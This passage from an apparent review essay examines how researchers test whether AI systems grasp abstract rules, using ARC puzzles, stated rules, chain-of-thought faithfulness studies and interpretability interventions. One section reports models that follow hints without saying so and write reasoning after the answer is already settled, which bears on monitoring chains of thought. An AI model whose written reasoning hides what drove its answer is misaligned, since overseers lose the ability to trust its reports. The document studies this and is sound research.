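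The models generally ran at low reasoning settings to save money, and more reasoning can help a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five uses on 37.6% of the public puzzles with a reasoning budget, but only 21.8% without one. The tests also leave out newer models. OpenAI's later models did much better than GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI-3, so PotARCin's results may understate what current systems can do.

There is no proper human comparison either, because nobody measured how often people can carry out all five uses. For P-ARC, team members tried each other's puzzles and kept those that at least one colleague could solve, sometimes after more than one attempt. In Beger and colleagues' earlier study, people solved 73% of the ConceptARC puzzles when they only had to produce the output grid. If they also succeeded 73% of the time at each of five uses, and their failures were independent, they would pass all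 five on about 21% of puzzles.

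## Asking for the rule and reading the reasoning

A tester can also ask a system which rule it used. When Claude Sonnet 4 solved the middle-colour puzzle, the testers learned of its reliance on code numbers only because they had asked for a rule as well as a grid. Asking for the rule means testers don't have to think of the one item that would expose a shortcut. But the stated rule is another output of the same system, so it may poorly describe how the system got its answer.

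### Training networks to name the rule

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) tried this with networks that could not write sentences. They generated 1.2 million training puzzles in the same format as RAVEN's. Each puzzle follows one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, under the rule "progression, shape, number", the panels in the first row might contain 1, 2 and 3 shapes, and those in the second row 2, 3 and 4. If the third row starts with 3 and 4, the missing panel should have 5.

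In some experiments, the network also had to name the rules by ticking items on a list of two kinds of object, five attributes and five relations. For the puzzle above, it should tick "shape", "number" and "progression".

The best network compared the panels in pairs. On new puzzles of the same kinds as the training puzzles, it chose the right panel 62.6% of the time without training in naming, and 76.9% with it. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and a network that saw only the eight possible answers scored 22.4%. Barrett and colleagues then held back particular shades, attributes or combinations from training and used them in the test:

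| What was new in the test | Without naming | With naming |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual puzzles | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Shades or sizes in between the familiar ones | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Pairs of rules not seen together | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Pairs of attributes not seen together | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Some combinations of relation, object and attribute | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 14.4% | 16.4% |
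| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Shades or sizes beyond the familiar range | 17.2% | 15.5% |

Learning to name the rules helped most when the test combined familiar parts in new pairs. It made almost no difference when the test applied a familiar relation to an attribute that no training rule had involved. When shape colour was left out of the training rules, the network scored close to chance on puzzles that used it, although it scored 85.2% on new puzzles of the kinds it had trained on. Barrett and colleagues contrast this with people, who would have little trouble applying a relation between coloured lines to coloured shapes. The network had learned to label relations for its training attributes, but not in a form it could apply to new ones.

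When the network named the rules correctly, it chose the right panel 87.4% of the time, and when it named them wrongly, 34.8%. Together with the overall accuracy of 76.9%, these figures imply that it named the rules correctly on about 80% of the puzzles. Identifying the relation mattered more than identifying the object or attribute, with accuracies of 86.8% and 32.1%. (The 87% and 32% in DeepMind's *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, a summary for general readers, are these figures for the relation alone.)

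We would expect such a gap if the network used the same knowledge to name the rule and to choose the panel, but also if some puzzles were hard to see. A network that can't make out the sizes of shapes will tend to name the wrong attribute and pick the wrong panel. Accuracy did vary greatly between types of puzzle. Before any training in naming the rule, it was 80.1% for puzzles about the number of shapes and 26.4% for those about their size.

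The network also doesn't use the rule it names to choose a panel, because it computes the two outputs side by side. Its ticks don't always identify the rules, either. A puzzle that applies "and" to the colour of shapes and "or" to the type of line has the same correct ticks as a puzzle with "and" and "or" swapped. So even a perfect list of ticks would leave some doubt about what the network had worked out.

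### Rules in words

Testers can ask a language model to state a rule in its own words, so its answer isn't limited to a list they chose. Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for a rule and an output grid for each of ConceptARC's 480 test grids, using a fresh session each time. They compared the results with unpublished data from the 2023 ConceptARC study, in which people saw the puzzles as images, drew the output and described their rule.

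The team read the rules and sorted them into three classes. An *intended* rule captures the concept the designers had in mind, an *unintended* rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern, and an *incorrect* rule does not fit the demonstrations.

Three models gave different rules for the same puzzle, in which each grid contains several shapes and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. Claude stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code and remove the first two. This fits the demonstrations, where the top and bottom shapes happen to come first in that order, but it gave the wrong grid in the test. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size, which did not fit all the demonstrations.

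Suppose a new grid has shapes of 6, 3, 4 and 5 cells, from top to bottom. The intended rule removes the shapes with 6 and 5 cells, Gemini's removes the ones with 3 and 4, and o3's removes only the one with 3. All three rules are clear enough to apply to any such grid, so a tester who reads them can predict these differences without running another test.

The models received the puzzles as text and could write and run Python code. The table shows how often they produced the correct grid and which class of rule they gave with it.

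| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (images) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and objects, shapes and lines less often.

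The figure for people is less certain than the one for o3, because the team couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the rules people gave with correct grids. Leaving those rules out raises the figure from 7% to about 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, since someone who understood the puzzle can still describe it vaguely, but the true gap could be smaller than 20 points. The 2023 study also collected no rules from people who drew the wrong grid, so we can't tell how many of them had found the intended rule but made a mistake applying it.

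Because classifying rules takes judgment, four members of the team independently classified 192 of them as a check. Pairs of raters agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing overall rates, though any one rule might be misclassified.

A single stated rule is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times, the overall rates barely changed, but each model's rule stayed in the same class in all three runs on only about 55% of the tests. Some of the changes may be due to the raters. On the full set, o3 stated the intended rule in about 57% of the tests in the run shown above. Across all its runs with text, which varied in reasoning effort and use of tools, it stated the intended rule at least once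 for 86% of the tests. o3 could apparently often find the intended concept, but it did not do so reliably.

With images, the models were better at stating the rule than at producing the grid. With tools, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of the tests and produced the right grid in 29.2%, compared with 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The raters found signs of misperception, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in 49% to 77% of the answers, depending on the model. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found a similar gap in text games. On puzzles about the attributes of items, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B did better when they gave the solution in one answer than when they had to act it out over several turns.

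All three models in Beger and colleagues' study date from 2025, and newer models may state different rules. The study is better evidence that models can produce the right grids without the intended concepts than of how often they do so today.

### Whether an unintended rule is a defect

Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules wrong. These rules fit the demonstrations, and a system that notices patterns people overlook could be useful, for instance in studying proteins. So a critic could say the study measures only how much a model resembles a person.

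The published percentages allow a further check, because they also cover the rules that accompanied wrong grids. We can therefore calculate how often each class of rule led to the right grid. For o3's intended rules, it is

$$\frac{0.756 \times 0.727}{0.756 \times 0.727 + 0.244 \times 0.094} \approx 0.96,$$

since 9.4% of its wrong grids also came with an intended rule. The same calculation for the other classes gives:

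| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |
| Incorrect | 35% | 16% | 24% |

Rules that fitted every demonstration in an unintended way failed on the test grid about half the time or more. Some of the difference may come from harder puzzles, which could lead to both odd rules and wrong grids. A grid also counts as right only if it matches the designers' rule, so the table can't show that the models reasoned badly. But ARC's puzzles require the solver to work out what a person would mean by a few examples, and unintended rules were a handicap in doing that.

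Unintended rules also differ in how far they generalise. If we swap two colour codes, a rule that relies on them can give a different answer even though the puzzle is the same. This is a defect unless the solver has reason to think the codes mean something.

Gemini's rule for a puzzle about "inside and outside" turned a magenta cell black if the cell touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Checking for a path to the edge is a reasonable way to define "outside", and it works for containers of any shape. But the rule applies to one cell at a time. If there were a solid three-by-three magenta square outside the container, the rule would turn the eight outer cells black and leave the middle one, which touches only magenta. Someone who thought of the square as one object would turn all of it black.

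A preliminary experiment suggests that using digits still affects the accuracy of a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.2. When Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 with symbols such as "?" and "&", the model's accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. It may have been using the order of the numbers, or it may have had more practice at reading grids of digits. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would help separate these explanations. People might also use the numbers if they were given the puzzles as digits, but nobody has tested this.

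Another way to deal with the ambiguity is to give enough examples to leave only one possible rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) did this in *Beyond Prediction*, using items whose attributes are each low, medium or high. A rule might be "temperature is high and pressure is not low". The researchers gave four models, the newest from January 2025, 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to exclude every other rule of the permitted kind. The models often predicted the labels of new items accurately but failed to state the complete rule. They typically included irrelevant attributes or allowed too many levels of the relevant ones.

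Unintended but valid rules can't explain these failures. But the standard was strict, because a stated rule had to label every possible item correctly, or every item in a sample of about 4,000 when there were too many to check. A model can also predict labels by comparing a new item with similar examples, and then it may have no complete rule to state. When Liu and colleagues trained a model both to state rules and to predict labels, its stated rules improved substantially and its predictions did not get worse. Its stated rules also improved when the rules combined conditions in ways the model had not seen in that training.

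### Reading a record of play

In ARC-AGI-3, a model makes many moves and writes about its plans along the way, so testers can see its theory of the game develop. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays from two models that both scored under 1%. For each game, the team wrote down a correct strategy. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with that strategy, and a person checked the findings.

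The models' most common problem was noticing what an action did but not why it was useful. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 saw by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never combined these actions to solve the game, which required rotating the container and then dipping it to reproduce a target pattern. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated the earlier game with the rotating symbol as a version of Breakout.

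In another game, ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions using a mistaken rule, that clicking teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required it to push shapes and match them to outlines, but Opus concluded that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered from this mistake.

A tester who saw only the first level would have concluded that Opus had learned the game. The reasoning already showed Opus's mistake, and the later moves confirmed that Opus was acting on a theory of this kind. That makes the case better evidence than a rule stated once, after a single answer.

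A model could also form a correct theory on one level and fail to carry it over to the next. In a game called ar25, Opus identified by its fourth step that its movements were mirrored, and it completed the first level. On the second level, it discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect in the same game but kept suggesting that it might be another game, such as Tetris or Pong, without committing to any theory. ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and GPT-5.5 struggled to settle on one at all, a difference that isn't visible in their similar scores.

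These are selected examples, and the analysis does not give the frequency of each failure. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning under the normal test conditions, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that encouraged it to describe its thinking. Its explanations therefore come from a different run than its official score, and being asked to explain may have changed how it played.

GPT-6 Astra, which later mastered these games, kept unusually compact notes. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in their planned order. Another note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize describes the notation as a shorthand that Astra made up as it played.

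In the Standard harness, these notes are all that Astra keeps from one move to the next, so they serve as its memory as well as an explanation for the testers. If Astra acts on something it learned ten moves ago and can't see on the screen, that information must have passed through the notes. Testers could check how Astra uses a particular note by changing a coordinate in it and watching whether Astra goes to the wrong place.

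But Astra got its best score in the other harness, which also preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. The readable notes are good evidence that Astra builds precise models of the games, but they leave out part of what it used in its most successful run.

### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

This evidence is more useful if the reasoning a model writes is the reasoning behind its answer. Researchers call this *faithfulness*, and they usually test it by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint.

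*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how this method developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues swayed models' answers by arranging the example answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority, but the models' explanations did not mention these influences. Anthropic's 2025 study tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still be incomplete.

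Young repeated the test with twelve models whose weights are public and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models admitted following a user's suggestion in about 54% of cases. A separate keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised. The gap may also arise because final answers are short and leave out many things. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

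This matters for the ConceptARC study because its rules came from the models' final answers, not from their chains of thought. The models were asked for a rule, whereas Young's models were not asked to mention hints. Still, a model could use the code numbers and then state the more natural rule, "take the middle". If so, 27% would underestimate how often o3's correct grids depended on something unintended. The figure could also be too high if a model recognised the middle cell but described it awkwardly.

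The risk seems to be lower on harder problems. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) found in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* that eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, often followed simple hints without saying so. Most of the models rarely did this when they had to calculate what the hint meant.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' written reasoning with the answers that could be predicted from their internal activity. On questions that mostly required recall, internal activity predicted the final answer well before the text revealed it, and the models kept writing as if they were still deciding. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became more predictable from its text and its internal activity at almost the same rate. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS.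 A model may therefore settle the colour of the middle cell almost at once and write its reasoning afterwards, while its account of a long puzzle is more likely to describe work it needed to do.

### A match between rule and grid

Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule, right or wrong, accurately described the grid that came with it. It did in 92% to 98% of the cases they examined, depending on the model and on whether the input was text or images. They consider this evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

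A match between the stated rule and the grid shows that the model's two outputs are consistent, but not that the model used the rule to produce the grid. In the middle-colour puzzle, Claude's rule and "take the middle" lead to the same grid, so a model could use one, state the other and pass the check. It could also find the answer some other way and then look for a rule that fits. A match is stronger evidence when the grid is wrong in an unusual way and the stated rule predicts exactly that mistake, because few other rules would produce it. Even then, the model might have produced the grid first and the rule second.

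Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a model's written reasoning can justify a decision that the experimenters caused. They could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of the examples, depending on the model and the test. In the examples where it changed, the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

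Testing a stated rule on new items is more informative than checking it against one grid. For instance, reordering the row in the middle-colour puzzle would show whether Claude follows the rule it stated. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) applied this standard to older models that had learned to classify text from examples. Reviewers read 200 of the models' stated rules and found no unexpected rule that described a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs. Every rule was either the expected one or did not fit the examples. The ConceptARC models often stated unexpected rules that did fit the demonstrations, but Beger and colleagues did not test whether the models would follow those rules on new grids.

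A rule that a model states may predict every new answer and still only describe the answers, without influencing them. To find out whether the rule influences the answers, experimenters have to change the rule. In the ConceptARC tests, the requested format put the rule before the grid, so experimenters could replace "middle" with "last" and let the model continue. If it still returned the middle colour, the written rule would have had no effect on the grid. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude models by cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. According to Young, the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

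## Examining the system's internal representations

Researchers with access to a neural network can look inside it instead of relying on what it writes. Each unit produces a number, called its *activation*, which changes with the input even when the weights stay the same. Researchers can record these activations, and can also overwrite them while the network is running, much as they can replace a word in a model's written rule.

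### Decoding and intervention

*Decoding* means recovering information from a network's activations. To decode the colour of the middle cell in a row, for example, researchers record the activations for many rows, train a small separate model to predict the colour from these activations, and test this *decoder* on new rows. *Intervention* means changing some of the activations and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes.

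Suppose a network solves the middle-colour puzzle with two internal units. Unit 1 holds the code of the middle cell, unit 2 holds the second smallest code in the row, and the network answers by copying unit 2. For the row 2, 5, 7, both units hold 5 and the answer is correct. A decoder can read the middle colour from unit 1 for every possible row, but decoding alone can't show whether the network uses it. Changing the units can. If we set unit 1 to 9, the network still answers 5, but if we set unit 2 to 9, it answers 9, so the network doesn't use the middle colour held in unit 1.

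A decoder may also compute something that the network did not. The row of digits already contains the middle colour, so a good enough decoder could find it before the network had computed anything. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network helps to detect this.

Interventions can mislead too. If we set unit 2 to 50, a value it never takes in normal use, the network's behavior may reveal little about how it usually works. *Activation patching* reduces this risk by copying activations from the network's run on another input. For instance, copying unit 2's activation from the run on the row 3, 8, 9 should change the answer from 5 to 8.

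### A trained learner and the ideal learner

The insect network described earlier makes nearly the same predictions as Bayes' rule, but it may or may not reach them in a similar way. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) investigated this question for small networks with memory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose 14 tasks simple enough to calculate the ideal learner's behaviour. Ten involved predicting the next observation, and four involved choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

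One of the prediction tasks used coins whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal prediction for heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2},$$

so after heads, tails, heads it is 3/5. The ideal learner only needs to remember two numbers, and the order of the flips doesn't matter.

The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal learners. Ten training runs from different random starts all ended close to the ideal. The networks had trained on sequences of 20 steps, but in the examples that Mikulik and colleagues show, they continued to match the ideal learner for 30 steps.

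The researchers then compared internal states, using the idea of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if we can translate every state of the other machine into one of its own, so that two conditions hold:

- after the same input, the two machines move to states that still correspond;
- corresponding states produce the same output.

To test this, Mikulik and colleagues trained a translator on 500 sequences and checked it on 500 others. They measured how close each translated state was to the real one, and how much the output changed when an agent used the translated state. In one direction, they inserted the translated state into the trained network's memory and observed how the network's output changed, which is a form of intervention.

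The ideal learner simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the ideal learner accurately. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks retain more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead the ideal learner to the same state but may lead a network to two different states. Both network states can be translated into the ideal learner's one state, but a translation in the other direction can produce only one network state. The method may also have contributed to the mismatch. The translation supplied only a few components of the network's state, and the researchers set the rest to their average values, creating a state the network may never reach by itself.

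In the slot-machine tasks, the states of untrained networks often translated into the ideal learner's about as well as those of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network ends up in a different state after almost every sequence of inputs, so a translator can recover the ideal learner's information from it. An untrained network doesn't use that information to make good choices, so the comparison of outputs was also needed.

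A lookup table could also produce the good match in one direction. Suppose a table like Block's has a separate entry for every sequence of coin flips, with the ideal prediction stored in each. The ideal learner would simulate this table perfectly, because we can translate each entry into its numbers of heads and tails. The table would fail to simulate the ideal learner, as the trained networks sometimes did. The networks' size is better evidence that they weren't tables. There are over a million sequences of 20 flips, and the networks for the prediction tasks had only about 10,000 weights. A table for 20 flips would also have had no entries for the next ten.

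The internal comparison supports the claim that the networks compute something close to Bayesian inference, and it revealed distinctions that didn't show in their behaviour. The match depends on the training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that produce agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral about both. This comparison isn't possible for most realistic tasks, because nobody can calculate the ideal learner.

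### How a model groups ARC tasks

To test whether a model has grasped an abstract concept, researchers can check whether it has similar representations for tasks that share the concept. Mondorf and colleagues did this for the 1,600 tasks in ConceptARC-100, on which even their best model often solved some items of a task and failed others. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations just after it had read a task's third demonstration, when it should have been able to infer the rule. They averaged the activations over eight sets of demonstrations to make the result depend less on particular grids.

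Each task is labelled with its concept and with the layout, selector and action that make it up. Actions include recolouring, removing and moving. For each of the four labels, the researchers compared a task with two others, one with the same label and one with a different label. They measured how often the task with the same label was the closer of the two. If the label made no difference, this would happen 50% of the time.

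The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B at layer 39, where grouping by action was strongest, and for VARC, the network with 18 million weights that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch.

| Shared label | Qwen3.5-27B | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

In Qwen's early layers, tasks with similar layouts were closest together, and grouping by action became stronger in later layers. Tasks with the same action might also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks with similar grids. The figure for action fell slightly, to 71.6%. Measuring only the grids' appearance, without the model, gave about 60% under the same conditions.

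The models therefore seem to represent "move an object" in a way that carries over between quite different puzzles. They group tasks less strongly by the concepts the test's designers intended. Some of the 64.5% for concepts may also come from actions, since half of the 16 concepts describe what to do with objects.

The models may still have a concept of "inside" despite the low figure for selectors. Suppose we represent each task by two numbers. The first is 0 for recolouring and 3 for moving, and the second is 0 for objects outside a container and 1 for objects inside. A task about moving objects inside is then at distance 1 from one about moving objects outside, but at distance 3 from one about recolouring objects inside. The tasks therefore group by action, even though the second number records whether the objects are inside. VARC's representations had some of this finer structure. Among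 tasks that expand the edges of objects, those about objects inside a region formed a separate group from those about objects outside.

These results all come from decoding, and Mondorf and colleagues say they haven't established whether the models rely on these representations. They suggest testing this by shifting a task's representation towards another group and seeing whether the model starts to perform that group's action.

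### Symbols for a pattern of words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) carried out interventions like this for a simpler abstract rule in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Meta's Llama3-70B sequences that followed either an ABA or an ABB pattern. For example, after "cat dog cat" and "sun cup sun", the model should complete "pen hat" with "pen". The words were arbitrary, so associations between them didn't help. With two examples in the prompt, the model was right 95% of the time.

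Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves these problems in three stages, each carried out by a different group of *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to later ones:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* compare the words in each example and mark each word's role, A or B.
2. *Symbolic induction heads* use the sequence of roles to predict which role comes next.
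3. *Retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

To test this, they patched activations between two prompts. In one prompt, the example was "cat dog cat" and the unfinished sequence was "pen hat". In the other, they were "dog cat cat" and "hat pen". Both examples end with "cat", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. The correct completion is "pen" in both prompts. If the heads carried only the word "cat" or the answer "pen", copying their activations from one prompt to the other would change nothing. If they carried the role, the model should shift towards answering "hat". Patching the heads in the first two stages had this effect.

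The researchers also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead started with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same drop.

This is stronger evidence of an abstract rule than a high score would be, because the experimenters changed a role and predicted which wrong answer would follow. However, the symbols were imperfect because the activations also contained some information about the particular words, which might help explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others. The main patching experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they don't show why it fails on the 5% of prompts it gets wrong.

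In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used the same task to show that networks can score equally well using different mechanisms. They trained small transformers from scratch. In normal training, any word could appear as A or B. In a biased version, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network with biased training could identify the pattern from the third word alone, without comparing the words in the example, because a word from the A half in that position always meant ABA.

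Both kinds of network were almost always right on new prompts of the kind they had trained on. Li and Webb then changed the activations at the third word, subtracting the average for one pattern and adding the average for the other. After normal training, this switched the network's answer to the one required by the other pattern in 98% of cases, but after fully biased training it almost never did.

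A behavioural test can expose this shortcut too. When Li and Webb swapped the A words and B words in the test, networks that had learned a vocabulary of 100 words with full bias failed, but those with larger vocabularies passed. The number of training patterns also affected the mechanism. With 100 words and no bias, the intervention worked in 5% of cases for networks trained on two patterns and 95% for those trained on ten. Much longer training on two patterns eventually raised the 5% figure sharply, after the networks were already answering correctly.

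### A map that the model cannot use

A model can form a new representation from its prompt and still fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation *deployable* if it plays a causal role in the model's response and *inert* if it doesn't.

Lepori and colleagues arranged unrelated words on a grid, such as four by four, and generated a long list of words by moving at random from one cell to a neighbouring one. The model saw only the list. Earlier work by Park and colleagues had found that the activations for words in nearby cells become similar after enough words, so the model's internal representation comes to resemble the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this for three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, all of which have public weights. They also tested words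 arranged in a line.

In the first experiment, the model had to give a word that could come next in a list. It did this reliably when it could continue the list directly. It did much worse when the list was in the user's message and it had to answer in its reply, although only a few words and formatting marks separated the list from the answer. The grid was equally clear in the model's activations in both cases.

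In the second experiment, the models had to use the grid for a different task. After the list, they were given several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "go two cells down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time for both one-step and two-step rules. For one step, this is a weak result, because always guessing some neighbour that had appeared in the list would have given 33%. That strategy doesn't work for two steps, so the models apparently made some use of the grid there. Results on the larger grid were poor.

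The models could often infer the rule if they were told where the words were. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy rose considerably, to over 75% for some models on the four-by-four grid. The researchers also found that the activations for words in the later pairs reflected the grid less accurately than those for the same words in the list. The models may have failed partly because the map doesn't carry over to the place in the text where they need it.

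Lepori and colleagues inferred from the models' failures that the representations were inert, without overwriting any activations to check. A more direct test would be to copy the activations from the list to the later pairs and see whether accuracy improved. The internal map may also have been too imprecise to be useful, since distances between activations can match distances on the grid fairly well on average without identifying a particular cell.

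Four commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on the second experiment when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost always right when given the coordinates. Newer models may do better, but a tester who had only decoded the grid from the smaller models would have overestimated what those models could do with it.

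### Addition, and what a model can put into words

A model's internal process can also differ from the one it describes, as Anthropic found in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the two pathways together give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The paper also traced how the model plans poems and reasons in several hidden steps, as *J-Space* (2026) recounts.

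When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. As in the middle-colour puzzle, checking the explanation against the answer would not reveal that the model had used a different method. Even some mistakes would look the same, since forgetting to carry gives 85 and so does an estimate that is ten too low. The explanation probably didn't match the method because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add by training on the answers.

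*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by the company in July 2026, examined which representations a model can put into words. It introduced a method called the *Jacobian lens*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the method finds a pattern of activations that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to say the word immediately or later on. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model said "Rugby".

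The researchers then split the model's full representation of each concept into these word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical representation. Yet swapping them for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little effect on whether it can report the concept.

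A model can also use a property without representing its name. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage where the next word should be an adjective. It chose an adjective, but the pattern for the word "adjective" did not appear. When the researchers asked which part of speech came next, the pattern did appear and the model answered correctly. The same thing happened with the past tense. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this kind of processing to the way people adjust their posture without noticing.

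This matters for tests that ask a system to state its rule. If the system doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that it isn't using it, because it may be using the concept in a form that isn't represented as words. That could also be why Claude 3.5 Haiku did not describe its two pathways, though nobody has tested this with the lens. Some arithmetic is represented as words. When Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

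The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss a rule such as "remove the top and bottom shapes".

### Small parts of large models

Most of these findings concern a narrow task in one or a few models, so it is hard to know how far they extend. The ABA and ABB patterns are about as simple as an abstract rule can be. Even for this task, Li and Webb's small transformers applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B. They had similar symbol abstraction heads, but instead of using the other two kinds of head, they gradually transformed their representations of the two candidate words until the right one was ready for output. A simpler network with no attention heads responded to the intervention just as reliably, and Li and Webb don't know how it represents the rule.

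Nobody has shown that Llama uses its symbol heads for harder problems, such as ARC puzzles. To test this, researchers would need a specific hypothesis about what each part of the model does, and would then have to repeat the interventions on such problems.

Outsiders usually can't examine the internal representations of the strongest models, because companies rarely give them access to the weights or activations. Lepori and colleagues had no access to the activations of Gemini or GPT-5, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the grid in words. They counted any mention of a grid of the right size as correct, but the models still sometimes failed. Anthropic can examine Claude, but outsiders can only try Anthropic's methods on other models.

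### Several explanations of one network

Even with full access to a system's internals, several procedures could still fit the same finite set of observations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to check every possible explanation of certain kinds. The network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

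To find out whether the network used a particular method, researchers replaced an intermediate value in the method with the value it would have for a different input. They made the corresponding change to the network's activations and checked whether the method and the network still gave the same output. More than one method passed this test perfectly, and each one fitted several different groups of units. The researchers also looked for smaller parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found many, and these parts also had more than one consistent interpretation.

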